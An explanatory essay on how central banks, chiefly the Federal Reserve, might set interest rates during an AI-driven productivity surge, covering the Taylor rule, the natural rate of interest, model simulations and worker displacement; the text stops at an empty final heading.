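# How Central Banks Should Set Interest Rates During a Rapid AI Productivity Surge

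## How central banks set interest rates and where productivity enters

A central bank influences the economy mainly by setting a short-term interest rate. It usually raises the rate when spending exceeds what the economy can produce, because prices then rise faster, and cuts it when spending falls short and people lose their jobs. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this decision harder. If AI lets workers produce more per hour, the economy can grow faster without inflation. But firms are already investing heavily in data centres and chips, and households may spend more because they expect to be richer, before most of the extra output exists. Some workers may also lose their jobs to AI. Economists disagree about whether these effects together call for lower or higher interest rates.

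The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when computers spread through American business. In 1996 it held its rate steady, partly because its chairman, Alan Greenspan, suspected that productivity was growing faster than the statistics showed.

### From the policy rate to spending, jobs and prices

A central bank sets a policy rate. In the United States this is the federal funds rate, which banks pay one another to borrow reserves (their deposits at the Fed) overnight. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), made up of the Fed's governors and a rotating group of regional Reserve Bank presidents, votes on a target range for it. The Fed keeps the rate in that range mostly by paying interest on reserves. *Monetary Policy*, an official Federal Reserve primer, explains that a bank that can earn a given rate at the Fed has little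 reason to lend for less.

Households don't borrow at the federal funds rate, but rates on credit lines and floating-rate mortgages follow it quickly. Fixed rates on longer loans depend more on where lenders expect the policy rate to go over the life of the loan, so the FOMC's statements about the future affect them too. Lowering the rate on a $300,000 thirty-year mortgage from 6.4 percent, the going rate in July 2026, to 5.4 percent would reduce the monthly payment by about $190. Lower rates also tend to raise share prices and weaken the dollar, which makes American goods cheaper abroad. In response, families buy more cars, firms go ahead with projects that were barely unprofitable before, and employers hire. If firms then struggle to meet demand, prices rise faster. A rate increase has the opposite effects, and either change takes time to work through the economy.

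Borrowers and savers respond to the real policy rate, which is the policy rate minus inflation. A savings account that pays 4 percent while prices rise 3 percent adds only about 1 percent to what the saver can buy. If inflation rises to 5 percent and the account still pays 4, the saver can buy less than before and borrowers gain, even though the posted rate has not changed.

### Two goals, only one of them with a number

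Congress has told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, known as the dual mandate. (The law also lists moderate long-term interest rates, which the Fed expects to follow from the other two.) The Fed's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) defines stable prices as inflation of 2 percent a year, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which covers a broad range of what households buy. At that rate, a basket of shopping that costs $100 today costs $102 in a year and about $122 in ten years. The Fed aims for more than zero inflation because a little inflation keeps interest rates slightly higher in normal times, which leaves more room to cut them in a slump.

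The FOMC sets no numerical target for employment. It aims for the highest level the economy can sustain with stable prices, while accepting that this level cannot be measured directly and changes for reasons monetary policy does not control. Economists often express the same idea as the NAIRU, the lowest unemployment rate at which inflation does not accelerate. The NAIRU is never zero, because even in a thriving town a nurse who has just moved there may need two months to find a job. When unemployment falls below the NAIRU, employers short of staff raise wages to compete for workers and pass the cost on in higher prices. In *Navigating economic shocks*, Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson (2026) noted that the Congressional Budget Office puts a closely related measure at 4.4 percent, when actual unemployment was 4.2 percent.

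The two goals usually call for the same interest rate policy, because weak spending brings both low inflation and high unemployment. When they conflict, the FOMC promises a "balanced approach" that weighs how far inflation and employment are from their goals and how long each will take to return, which leaves a good deal to judgement.

### How productivity lowers costs

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Suppose a bakery makes 50 loaves per hour of work and pays its bakers $25 an hour. Its unit labour cost, the labour cost of each loaf, is then 50 cents. Growth in unit labour cost is roughly wage growth minus productivity growth.

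If wages rise 4 percent and productivity rises 1.5 percent, unit labour cost rises about 2.5 percent. If productivity rises 2.5 percent instead, unit labour cost rises only about 1.5 percent. A firm whose prices follow its labour costs can then raise them by one percentage point less while giving its workers the same pay rise. This is the cost channel, the most direct route from productivity to inflation.

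The American figures are close to the example. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), hourly pay in nonfarm business rose 4.5 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026 and productivity rose 2.1 percent, so unit labour cost rose 2.4 percent. Officials used the same reasoning in the Federal Reserve's *Recent Economic and Financial Developments* (2026), which went to Congress in July. They judged that, with productivity growing strongly, current wage growth was roughly consistent with 2 percent inflation over time. Inflation was 4.1 percent at the time, but energy prices and tariffs had pushed up costs other than labour.

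Two things can weaken this channel. First, firms may keep the saving as profit instead of passing it on through prices. Labour's share of nonfarm business output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, and that share falls only when prices rise faster than unit labour costs. Second, workers may win bigger raises. If wage growth rises from 4 to 5 percent to match the extra point of productivity growth, unit labour costs will again rise 2.5 percent.

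Labour productivity also mixes two sources of growth. The bakery can get more loaves per hour by buying a second oven or by scheduling its existing ovens better. Only better scheduling raises total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The distinction matters for AI because firms are buying so much equipment to use it, and they have to finance that equipment.

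### Capacity and the natural rate of interest

Potential output is the level an economy can sustain without pushing inflation up or down. The output gap is actual output minus potential, as a percentage of potential. Suppose a bakery can make 1,000 loaves a day indefinitely. With overtime it makes 1,050, but the staff are tired and want more money. Its output gap is plus 5 percent. If a better oven then raises sustainable output to 1,100 and the bakery still sells 1,050 loaves, the gap becomes minus 4.5 percent, and the owner has good reason to look for new customers.

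Officials cannot observe an economy's potential output directly, so they estimate it from statistics that agencies later revise. They have to set rates using real-time data, the figures available on the day of the decision. Later revisions can be large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026, then raised the estimate to 2.1 percent.

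The natural rate of interest, written r* and also called the neutral rate, is the real interest rate that keeps output at potential with stable inflation. In a town with one credit union, for example, deposits and loan requests might balance at a real rate of 1 percent. If local firms then discover a profitable new machine, they will all want loans, while residents who are confident of better pay will save less. Deposits and loans might now balance only at 2 percent. Jefferson expects AI to raise r* in the same way, by increasing investment and reducing saving, if it raises productivity growth permanently. He cautions that past data show only a noisy link between productivity growth and real interest rates, and that r* could be pulled down if the gains go mainly to the rich, who save more of their income.

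### The Taylor rule

In 1993 the economist John Taylor showed that a short formula came close to describing what the Fed had done from 1987 to 1992. The Taylor rule, with i for the policy rate and π for inflation, is:

i = r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5 × gap

The rule works like a thermostat, responding more strongly the further inflation is from its target. Inflation appears twice in the rule, so each extra percentage point of inflation raises the policy rate by 1.5 points. The real policy rate therefore rises too, which slows spending. If the central bank raised its rate only point for point with inflation, real borrowing costs would stay the same.

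If r* is 1 percent, inflation is 3 percent and the output gap is zero, the formula gives 1 + 3 + 0.5 + 0, or 4.5 percent. The table shows what happens if one of the estimates behind that answer is wrong.

| Case | r* | Inflation | Output gap | Policy rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original estimates | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Potential output is really 2 percent higher | 1 | 3 | −2 | 3.5 |
| r* is really one point higher | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5.5 |
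| Both | 2 | 3 | −2 | 4.5 |

The effect of a productivity surge on interest rates is disputed because it can increase both the economy's capacity and the demand for funds. Two economists may agree that AI is raising productivity and still end up two points apart on rates, because one is thinking of the extra capacity and the other of the extra demand for funds. Kevin Warsh, who was President Trump's nominee to lead the Fed when Axios published *How AI complicates things for the Fed*, argued that an AI surge would allow rapid growth without inflation, a view that favours lower rates. The usual reply is that strong investment raises r*. In the last row, the two effects cancel only because of the numbers chosen. Lower production costs affect the rate separately, by reducing inflation. If they take inflation from 3 percent to 2, the formula gives a rate 1.5 points lower.

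Economists often use a New Keynesian model, the standard central-bank model, to work out which effect is stronger, and when. In this model, households look ahead and prices adjust slowly, as when a restaurant reprints its menu only once a year. The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) uses a simple version with households, firms and a central bank that follows a Taylor rule in which r* changes over time. Taylor originally fixed r* at 2 percent, which rules out any effect of AI on r*.

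The Fed consults several rules of this kind but follows none of them mechanically. One reason it gives in *Policy Rules and How Policymakers Use Them* is that new technology makes it hard to measure potential output, the natural rate of unemployment and r*, and to tell permanent changes from temporary ones.

### Oil shocks and productivity shocks

A supply shock is a change in what the economy can produce at a given cost. The textbook adverse case is a jump in the price of oil, like the one in 2026. Conflict with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and crude oil rose from $61 a barrel at the start of the year to around $95 in mid-April, according to Fed governor Christopher Waller in *One transitory shock after another* (2026). An adverse shock raises inflation and reduces output, so the Fed's two goals conflict. Higher interest rates restrain prices but reduce employment,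 and lower rates do the opposite.

Central banks commonly "look through" such a shock, leaving rates unchanged, because a one-time rise in the price level raises inflation only temporarily. If petrol goes from $3 to $4 a gallon and stays there, drivers keep paying more, but the rise drops out of the inflation rate after a year. Higher interest rates also act slowly. Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed in March 2026, told a Harvard audience that by the time a tightening took effect, "the oil price shock is probably long gone", as Tolomia reported for Quartz. Waller cautions that shocks can arrive in a row, as they did in 2021 and 2022. Even if each is temporary, together they can keep inflation high for so long that firms and workers start to build it into prices and pay.

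A favourable supply shock raises output and lowers inflation. A bumper harvest is a brief one that makes food cheap for a season. The central bank can look through that too, because potential output and r* will be about the same next year, so its existing estimates of them will still be usable.

A lasting favourable shock makes those estimates out of date, and no one knows at first by how much. *Supply Shocks and the Conduct of Monetary Policy* (Trehan, 1999) described this problem during the computer boom. Suppose potential output starts to grow 3 percent a year while officials still believe in 2 percent, and actual output keeps pace with potential. The true output gap stays at zero, but the measured gap is 1 percent after a year and about 4 percent after four, when the Taylor rule gives a policy rate two points too high. Officials would think the economy was overheating and keep tightening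 against a harmless boom. Falling inflation would suggest that their estimates were wrong, provided nothing else was pushing prices up.

A lasting productivity gain also changes behaviour before it arrives. A junior doctor who knows her salary will double in two years may buy a car on credit today. When news about future productivity changes spending now, economists call it a news shock. In its early stages, a lasting gain can therefore look like excess demand, with busy factories, shortages and rising prices. Jefferson treats the timing as critical because AI raises inflation if spending rises before productivity does, and lowers it if costs fall first.

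### What a central bank has to find out

The central bank has to judge whether the productivity surge is real, whether spending has outpaced it, and whether unemployment reflects weak demand or displacement, which is when workers lose jobs or tasks because a technology now does them.

It is reasonable to doubt the surge, because productivity also rises when demand is strong. A café with the same staff and coffee machine serves more customers per hour on a busy Saturday than on a wet Tuesday. Trehan raised the possibility that some or all of the 1990s pickup in productivity was this usual response to demand, in which case it would have faded with the boom. A central bank that mistakes such a pickup for new capacity will set rates too low.

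Even if the surge is real, its timing matters. Potential output may be about to rise by several percent, but this year's capacity has to meet this year's spending, and the formula uses today's output gap.

The question about unemployment changes the answer as much as the other two. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* (2026) gives a version of the Taylor rule that uses unemployment in place of output, so the last term is the longer-run unemployment rate minus the actual rate. Suppose unemployment rises from 4.4 to 5.4 percent. If the longer-run rate is still 4.4 percent, the extra unemployment comes from weaker spending, and the formula gives a policy rate one percentage point lower. If AI has raised the longer-run rate to 5.4 percent, the term is zero and the formula gives no cut. A call-centre worker laid off because fewer customers are ringing may get her job back when lower rates revive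 spending, but one replaced by a chatbot probably will not. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (2026), Fed governor Lisa Cook warned that rising unemployment in a productivity boom may not indicate slack, and that rate cuts might then be unable to reduce it without adding to inflation. She thought education and workforce policy were better suited to such job losses.

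## Economic theory: productivity gains that surprise and gains that are expected

In standard economic theory, the same surge in productivity can call for a lower or a higher interest rate, depending on whether people expect it. If households expect to be richer, they try to spend some of the money early, which raises the natural rate of interest, r*. Otherwise they have no reason to spend early, and the surge mainly lowers costs. Three equations of the New Keynesian model are enough to show why, but not how large each effect is, and Fed officials disagree about the sizes.

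### The model in three equations

Spending follows this equation:

output gap now = output gap expected next period − (1/σ) × (real policy rate − r*)

When the real policy rate is above r*, the return on saving is high enough that households put off purchases, and output falls below potential. σ (sigma) measures how much households dislike ups and downs in their spending. A family with a high σ wants to live about as well this year as next, so it won't postpone a holiday to earn slightly more interest on its savings.

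Another equation describes prices:

inflation now = β × inflation expected next period + λ × cost gap

The cost gap is how far the cost of making one more unit, relative to prices, is above its normal level. In *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, Lenzu (2026) splits the gap into wages and other input costs, which raise it, and productivity, which lowers it. λ (lambda) is small when firms rarely change their prices. Expected inflation has a weight β (beta) just below 1, because a restaurant that reprints its menu once a year has to cover next summer's costs as well as today's.

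Textbooks often use the output gap in place of the cost gap. Lenzu points out that this substitution requires restrictive assumptions, such as wages that adjust freely. If wages lag behind productivity, output can run above potential while costs are falling.

The third equation is the Taylor rule, with an r* that changes over time.

### Where r* comes from

Suppose a household is deciding whether to spend $100 now or lend it for a year. It would rather have the money now, partly from plain impatience, which economists measure by a rate ρ (rho). It may also expect to be richer next year, in which case an extra $100 will be worth less to it then. If its spending is going to grow by g percent, the value it puts on one more dollar falls by about σ × g percent. It will lend only if the interest makes up for both:

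real interest rate = ρ + σ × g

Now suppose the economy has no investment, so households consume everything that firms make. If wages and prices adjusted at once and people worked the same hours, consumption would grow as fast as productivity. The interest rate that leaves households content with that growth is the natural rate:

r* = ρ + σ × expected productivity growth

With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, expected growth of 1 percent a year gives an r* of 2 percent. If people come to expect growth of 2 percent, r* rises to 3 percent. A larger σ makes r* more sensitive to expected growth. At σ = 2, the same increase in expected growth raises r* from 3 percent to 5 percent.

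The formula includes only future growth. A productivity gain that has already happened therefore affects r* through the growth people expect next, so r* falls if they expect the gain to fade and rises if they expect it to keep building. The table uses ρ = 1 percent and σ = 1.

| Path of productivity | This year | Expected next year | Expected growth | r* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal growth | 100 | 101 | 1% | 2% |
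| A 2 percent jump, half of it gone by next year | 102 | 102 | 0% | 1% |
| A 2 percent jump that lasts | 102 | 103 | 1% | 2% |
| Faster growth from now on | 100 | 102 | 2% | 3% |

A temporary jump in productivity is like a bumper harvest. Every farmer wants to save for the leaner year ahead and few want to borrow, so the interest rate falls until they are content to eat well now. St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem (2026), in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, draws the same contrast between a temporary rise in the level of productivity and a persistent rise in its growth. He thinks the recovery in productivity since the pandemic is less likely to be very persistent, because automation and additional equipment have driven it. If he is right, the recovery gives little reason to raise estimates of r*.

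### The Chicago Fed's simulations

Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, applied this reasoning to AI at a Hoover Institution conference in May 2026. In September, four Chicago Fed economists, Gadi Barlevy, Jonas Fisher, Will Pennington and Alessandro Villa, published the simulations behind his speech as a letter from the bank. Their model has no investment, and wages, like prices, adjust slowly. They raise TFP growth by one percentage point a year for ten years, once as a repeated surprise and once with everyone knowing the whole path from the start.

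In the surprise version, productivity jumps every quarter for forty quarters, and each time people expect growth to return to normal in the next quarter. They see each gain as permanent but don't expect another, so r* doesn't change. Inflation falls and output rises above potential. The fall in inflation has the larger effect in the Taylor rule, so the rule gives a policy rate about 75 basis points (0.75 percentage points) lower for as long as the surge continues.

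When people foresee the surge, they expect to be richer and try to consume more right away, before most of the extra capacity exists. Restraining that spending takes a higher real interest rate, so r* rises, and the rule prescribes a policy rate about 50 basis points higher. The Chicago Fed economists report that inflation and the output gap behave much as they did in the surprise version. The rise in r* must therefore account for nearly all of the 125-basis-point difference between the two prescribed rates.

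Inflation falls even when everyone is trying to spend more. Wages are slow to catch up with productivity, so each unit costs less to make, whether or not anyone expected the gains. Firms that expect the gains make some of their price cuts early. For example, a baker who sets prices in January and knows that a better oven is arriving in March will charge less from January. The extra demand doesn't cancel out the fall in inflation, because the central bank has already raised the policy rate to restrain spending.

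Actual expectations will lie between constant surprise and perfect foresight. If the rate change implied by the rule varies linearly between those two cases, the effects cancel when people foresee about 60 percent of the surge. The rule implies a rate cut if they foresee less than that, and a rise if they foresee more.

Goolsbee thinks the AI boom is much more expected than surprising. Survey respondents expect AI to add roughly a percentage point to annual productivity growth over the next decade, according to the Hoover Institution's conference report (2026), so most of the boom is both expected and still to come. He compares a surprise boom to the mid-1990s and an expected one to 1999, when the Fed began raising rates. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) quotes him on "counting-the-chickens type of behavior" and gives the example of an investor who buys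 a boat with gains on Nvidia shares. Later in May, he argued that the AI investment cycle investors were counting on for relief might be part of the problem, as investingLive (2026) reported.

The surveys are weaker evidence than they look, because the model's result depends on spending, and people who say that AI will raise productivity may not have spent any more because of that belief.

Goolsbee also argues for acting early. In another simulation, people foresee the surge, but the central bank leaves r* unchanged in its rule and raises rates only after inflation or the output gap has moved. Inflation then rises above target and falls below it only after about five years. Output overheats far more than if the bank had tracked r* from the start, and the policy rate ends up higher.

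If r* has risen by 1.25 points and a central bank following the Taylor rule ignores it, the real policy rate starts 1.25 points too low. The rule adds only half a point to the real rate for each point of inflation above target or of output above potential, so inflation and the output gap would have to rise by a combined 2.5 points before the real rate caught up with r*.

But the simulation gives the bank that tracks r* its exact value, which no actual central bank knows. According to the Hoover Institution, Goolsbee later agreed at the conference that uncertainty about AI's effects might be a reason to wait and see.

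### Do households spend ahead of the gains?

Fed governor Christopher Waller, who was on the same panel, doubted that expected wealth affects spending much. One reason he gave was that people are slow to change the standard of living they are used to, so a junior doctor may keep her old car for a while even when she is sure of a large pay rise. The other was that many households live hand to mouth and can't borrow against any higher income they expect, so they can't spend it early.

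The Chicago Fed economists added both features to their model. They set the strength of habit at 0.7 (zero means no habit), which is within the usual range of estimates. Consumption responded more smoothly, but the policy rate still fell after surprise productivity gains and rose when people expected them. The same was true when they made about a third of households live hand to mouth, a share they consider realistic, and when they combined the two changes. The results held even when 99 percent of households lived hand to mouth.

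That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because people in this model cannot save in aggregate. There is nothing to invest in, and every loan has a borrower. r* is therefore the rate at which the people who could save or borrow choose to do neither, and their number hardly affects it. The replies also concern the direction in which r* moves, while Waller's doubt was about the size of the effect.

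The Chicago result depends on the sizes of two large, opposing effects. In the foreseen version, lower inflation, net of the output gap, reduces the policy rate by about 75 basis points, while the rise in r* adds about 125. If r* rose by less than 75 basis points, the rule would call for a cut even when everyone foresaw the surge.

Some estimates are that low. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) compared professional forecasts of ten-year growth with ten-year real interest rates across many countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53. If r* rose by 53 basis points and the other terms stayed the same, the policy rate in the foreseen case would be about 22 basis points lower, rather than 50 higher as in the Chicago model.

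This doesn't refute the Chicago result. A different σ would change the other terms a little, and errors in measuring expectations tend to push estimates like these towards zero. Changes in expected growth also explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates, so the estimates could be far off in either direction. Still, the sign of the Chicago result for a foreseen surge depends on a number whose value economists have not established.

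### Adding investment and delay

The simulations leave out investment, the most visible part of the AI boom. According to Lenzu, capital spending by five of the largest American technology companies was growing by more than 65 percent a year by the third quarter of 2025. The Chicago Fed economists say that adding capital doesn't change the direction of their results but does change how an economy responds to good news.

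Households that expect to be richer want to consume more now. A country can allow this by investing less, which can soften the rise in r* but leaves it with less capacity later. If it had no investment to cut, it couldn't consume any of next year's output this year. Firms, though, want funds to build data centres and buy chips, which pushes r* up. The economist Kenneth Rogoff stressed this need for funds at the conference. According to the Hoover Institution's account, he doubted that AI would lower inflation, since the Fed determines inflation in the long run, and thought the real question was how AI would affect the real interest rate. He expected the rate to rise, so that people would put off spending their future wealth and save enough to finance AI.

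In the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026), Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan used a larger model that includes investment and a government. They studied a news shock in which households and firms learn that productivity will be substantially higher in four quarters. Households immediately spend more, and firms modestly increase investment to prepare. Output growth and inflation both rise, and the central bank raises its rate. If the gains arrive on time, potential output rises, inflation moves back towards 2 percent and the central bank can cut its rate.

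In another version of the model, the bank holds its rate constant throughout, and output and inflation jump by much more at first. When the productivity gains arrive, they raise the neutral rate, so the unchanged policy rate becomes more stimulative just when the economy least needs stimulus. Inflation stays above target even though productivity has improved.

In the most pessimistic version, the gains never come. For three quarters the economy looks the same as it would if the news were true, because nobody knows that it is false. Then output and investment growth drop sharply. Inflation stays high because potential output never rose and the pressure from the earlier spending persists. The central bank keeps its rate above normal while growth stagnates.

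In this model, the early rate rise is the same whether or not the productivity gains arrive. The central bank can therefore act before it knows whether AI will raise productivity, as long as it can tell whether people are already spending as if it will. Similarly, Musalem would restrain demand now and lower the policy rate later if higher productivity brings inflation down.

*The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, by Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), compares productivity gains that people anticipate with gains that they don't. It uses a model of the American economy with many industries that buy from one another. TFP growth rises for ten years, with larger gains in industries whose jobs are more exposed to AI, such as finance, and smaller gains in less exposed ones, such as farming. When nobody anticipates the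 gains, inflation falls at first, then picks up as higher incomes and investment add to demand. The policy rate therefore falls and later climbs above its starting level.

This is a more believable surprise than the Chicago version, in which people fail to learn for ten years that productivity growth has risen. It also suggests that a rate cut at the start of a surge may be right and still have to be reversed later.

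When households and firms anticipate productivity gains, inflation rises immediately, according to *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*. The same increase in total productivity raises output twice as much when it occurs in industries that make consumer goods as when it occurs in those that make investment goods.

When people expect the gains, inflation rises at first in the BIS and St. Louis models but falls in the Chicago model. Timing probably explains part of the difference. In the Chicago model, productivity starts to improve immediately, which lowers costs, while in the St. Louis model there is a year of extra spending before any gains arrive. The policy rule also matters, because inflation rises in the Chicago model too when the central bank is prevented from tracking r*. A forecast that an expected AI boom will lower inflation therefore depends on early gains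 and on a central bank that has already raised rates in line with r*.

In *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) think AI's productivity gains are more likely to come as a surprise than to be expected, based on earlier technologies of similar breadth. The current boom fits neither case well. Investors and technology firms clearly expect large gains, which counts against the surprise case. But in the BIS model, people who expect the gains consume more and invest less, whereas AI investment has surged.

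AI may also raise costs before it lowers them. Lenzu describes how firms that adopt it have to clean up data, retrain staff and redesign the way they work, which takes people away from production. An insurer might spend a year running its old claims system alongside a new one and process fewer claims per employee than before. If this happens widely while optimism lifts spending, higher costs and stronger demand both push inflation up. None of the surges in the Chicago simulations includes this initial fall in productivity.

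### If growth became much faster

Some researchers expect far more from AI than an extra percentage point of growth a year. Chow and colleagues define beneficial transformative AI as technology that raises world economic growth above 30 percent a year. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 30 percent implies a real interest rate of 31 percent. (Their formula has 1/σ where this section has σ, but the two are equal when σ is 1.) With inflation at 2 percent and no output gap, the Taylor rule would give a policy rate of 33 percent, but a central bank that still believed r* was 2 percent would set the rate at 4 percent.

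Their formula also covers the possibility that AI kills everyone. People save less when they may not live to spend their savings, so a 1 percent annual risk of extinction adds about one percentage point to the real interest rate.

Uncertainty about growth lowers the real interest rate, because people who can't tell how rich they will be save as a precaution. The effect is modest in the simplest version of the model. If growth averaged 30 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, uncertainty would lower the real rate by about 2 percentage points.

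Two other objections imply that growth might not raise real interest rates at all. If people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's, growth that made everyone equally richer would give them no reason to borrow more or save less. The same would be true if AI kept producing new goods so attractive that an extra dollar stayed just as valuable to people as they got richer. For example, a 95-year-old who expects someone to invent a treatment for ageing has good reason to save for it, however rich she already is. Chow and colleagues accept both points but expect real rates to rise as long as growth makes an extra dollar matter less to people.

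The timing of growth matters more to a central bank than to a bond investor. In the simple formula, this year's r* depends on growth over the coming year. If people learned today that growth would reach 30 percent in 2036, yields on bonds that run through 2036 should rise immediately, but this year's r* would not change. Spending might still rise early, as in the St. Louis Fed model, and the central bank would have to respond, but it wouldn't need a 33 percent policy rate until the growth was about to begin.

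Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Contrary to the simple formula's prediction, long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, expected general AI sooner.

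In a standard model, that would mean investors reacted by expecting slower growth in consumption or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations that are compatible with faster growth: the gains might go mainly to wealthy people who save a lot, or faster growth might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right. But a central bank that had raised its estimate of r* after every impressive AI release would have been moving it in the opposite direction from bond yields.

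### The case for low rates to speed innovation

All of these models assume that monetary policy does not affect productivity. But research and the adoption of new technology cost money, and firms do less of both when borrowing is expensive. Low rates might therefore raise productivity growth and so reduce inflation later. Musalem acknowledges this mechanism and cites, among other work, Patrick Moran and Albert Queralto's *Innovation, Productivity, and Monetary Policy* (2018) and Luca Fornaro and Martin Wolf's *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation* (2022).

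The St. Louis Fed model can't rule this out, because it takes the path of productivity as given. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan note that if firms adopt AI gradually, tighter credit that curbs investment could slow adoption, and easier credit could speed it up. The cost of credit may also matter more than it did when the boom began. According to Lenzu, by late 2025 the companies building AI infrastructure were quickly shifting from funding it with their own earnings to borrowing.

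Musalem replies that the policy takes "a lot of faith", both that AI will raise productivity growth and that the central bank's rate will make much difference to investment in it. The policy also requires the public to keep believing that inflation will return to target. If people stop believing this, lenders will ask for higher long-term rates, and a low policy rate could make data centres more expensive to finance.

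The policy rate is poorly targeted for this purpose, because a cut makes mortgages and car loans cheaper along with AI investment, and much of the extra demand would add nothing to productivity. If the additional spending raised wage growth by half a percentage point, productivity growth would have to rise by the same amount to stop unit labour costs from growing faster, and wages would probably respond first. The policy would be less risky in an economy with idle workers and inflation at or below target, where additional demand does little harm while the central bank waits to see whether innovation follows. When Musalem spoke in May 2026, inflation was well above target and the labour market was stable.

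## Economic theory: when the technology displaces workers

The models in the previous section assume that AI makes every worker more productive. But AI may also let firms do without some workers; an insurer, for example, might replace its claims clerks with software. Such displacement can affect the right interest rate in three ways.

- The clerks spend less because they have lost their wages, so local restaurants lose customers and lay off cooks. Lower interest rates can offset this by reviving spending.
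- The money that used to pay the clerks goes to the insurer's owners, who save more of their income. The extra saving lowers r*, so the central bank needs a lower rate just to keep spending where it was.
- The clerks may lack the skills for the jobs that are vacant. Unemployment then rises while other employers are still short of staff, which means that the NAIRU has risen. Lower interest rates would mostly add to inflation.

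All of these can happen at once. Displacement could also lower the NAIRU if it makes people who still have jobs afraid to ask for raises, as Greenspan suspected computers did in the 1990s.

### Replacing workers task by task

Economists often study automation with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which production consists of many tasks. Some tasks require people, and firms use either people or machines for the rest, whichever is cheaper. Better technology increases the number of tasks that machines can do.

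Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, use a simple version in which every task receives the same share of spending. If machines do a share J of the tasks, then:

workers' income = (1 − J) × output

With J at 0.40 and output at 100, workers earn 60. If AI raises J to 0.43 and output stays the same, they earn 57. Output has to rise by about 5 percent for workers as a group to earn 60 again. Automation has a displacement effect, which reduces workers' share of output, and a productivity effect, which raises output. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for those with a small productivity effect, such as a phone menu that replaces a receptionist but saves the firm very little.

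Fornaro and Wolf assume that this increase in J eventually raises potential output by 10 percent, so workers earn about 63. But firms need years to build the equipment, and until then workers earn less than before. Fornaro and Wolf call their choice of numbers highly speculative.

### How automation can cause a slump

In this model, workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital, the richest tenth of the population, save part of their income. At first, workers earn and spend 60. Owners earn 40, and their consumption plus spending on new equipment also totals 40.

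Now J rises to 0.43 and the central bank keeps the real interest rate unchanged. If output stayed at 100, owners would earn 43, but spending on their consumption and on equipment would rise by less than 3. Firms would have unsold goods and would cut production, reducing everyone's income. Output stops falling when owners' income is back to 40, which matches this spending. Since 40 is 43 percent of 93, output falls by 7 percent, to 93, and workers' income falls from 60 to 53.

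This happens even though the economy could produce more than before. Each firm saves money by automating, but its former workers buy less from other firms. If the central bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, the same automation leads to a boom.

Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump. They acknowledge that AI might raise long-run growth, which might lead owners to consume and invest more. In their model, firms also hold back investment because they expect weak sales, whereas actual AI investment has surged. A slump of this kind is therefore more likely after the investment boom ends.

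### Why a lower labour share may reduce r*

If $10,000 of income moves from a family that saves 5 percent of it to one that saves 20 percent, total saving rises by $1,500. Unless someone wants to borrow or invest that money, the interest rate has to fall until someone does.

Mian, Straub and Sufi measured this effect in *What Explains the Decline in r\*?*, using American household surveys from 1950 to 2019. They compared households born around the same time so that age differences would not distort the results. The top tenth by income saved 10 to 20 percentage points more of their income than everyone else, and their share of income rose by almost 15 percentage points after the early 1980s. As a result, their saving rose by 3 to 3.5 percent of national income, while r\* fell steadily over the same period.

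The study is about income inequality in general, and automation might have a smaller effect on saving. If AI replaces well-paid lawyers and programmers, much of the income it moves will go from one group of savers to another.

In "The R*–Labor Share Nexus" (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), Sophia Cho and New York Fed president John Williams compare workers' share of income with estimates of r*. The labour share was between 60 and 65 percent from 1970 to 2000 and has since fallen to about 55 percent. Estimates of r* fell from between 2.5 and 4 percent to about 1 percent. An r* one percentage point lower is associated with a labour share about 2.5 points lower.

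Cho and Williams warn that the link between r* and the labour share may not be causal, since other changes could have lowered both. They also expect that faster trend growth could raise both. If an AI surge raised growth but lowered the labour share, that combination would be unusual, and their estimate would be a poor guide to how r* would respond.

Some of the fall in the labour share may also reflect how business owners report their pay. A newsletter post by econjared, *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, describes research that attributes about a third of the decline to labour income that now counts as business income, mostly in fields such as professional services, finance and health care. A doctor who owns her practice and takes her pay as profit lowers the measured labour share, but apart from any tax she avoids, she has no more money to save than before.

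Even if automation lowers r*, it may not do so at first. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, r* rises while firms are buying the new equipment, then falls below its starting level once the boom ends and workers' weaker spending matters more. If equipment is slow and costly to install, the early rise can disappear. With data-centre investment still surging, the shift of income to owners is a better argument for lower rates later than for lower rates now.

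### Inflation during automation

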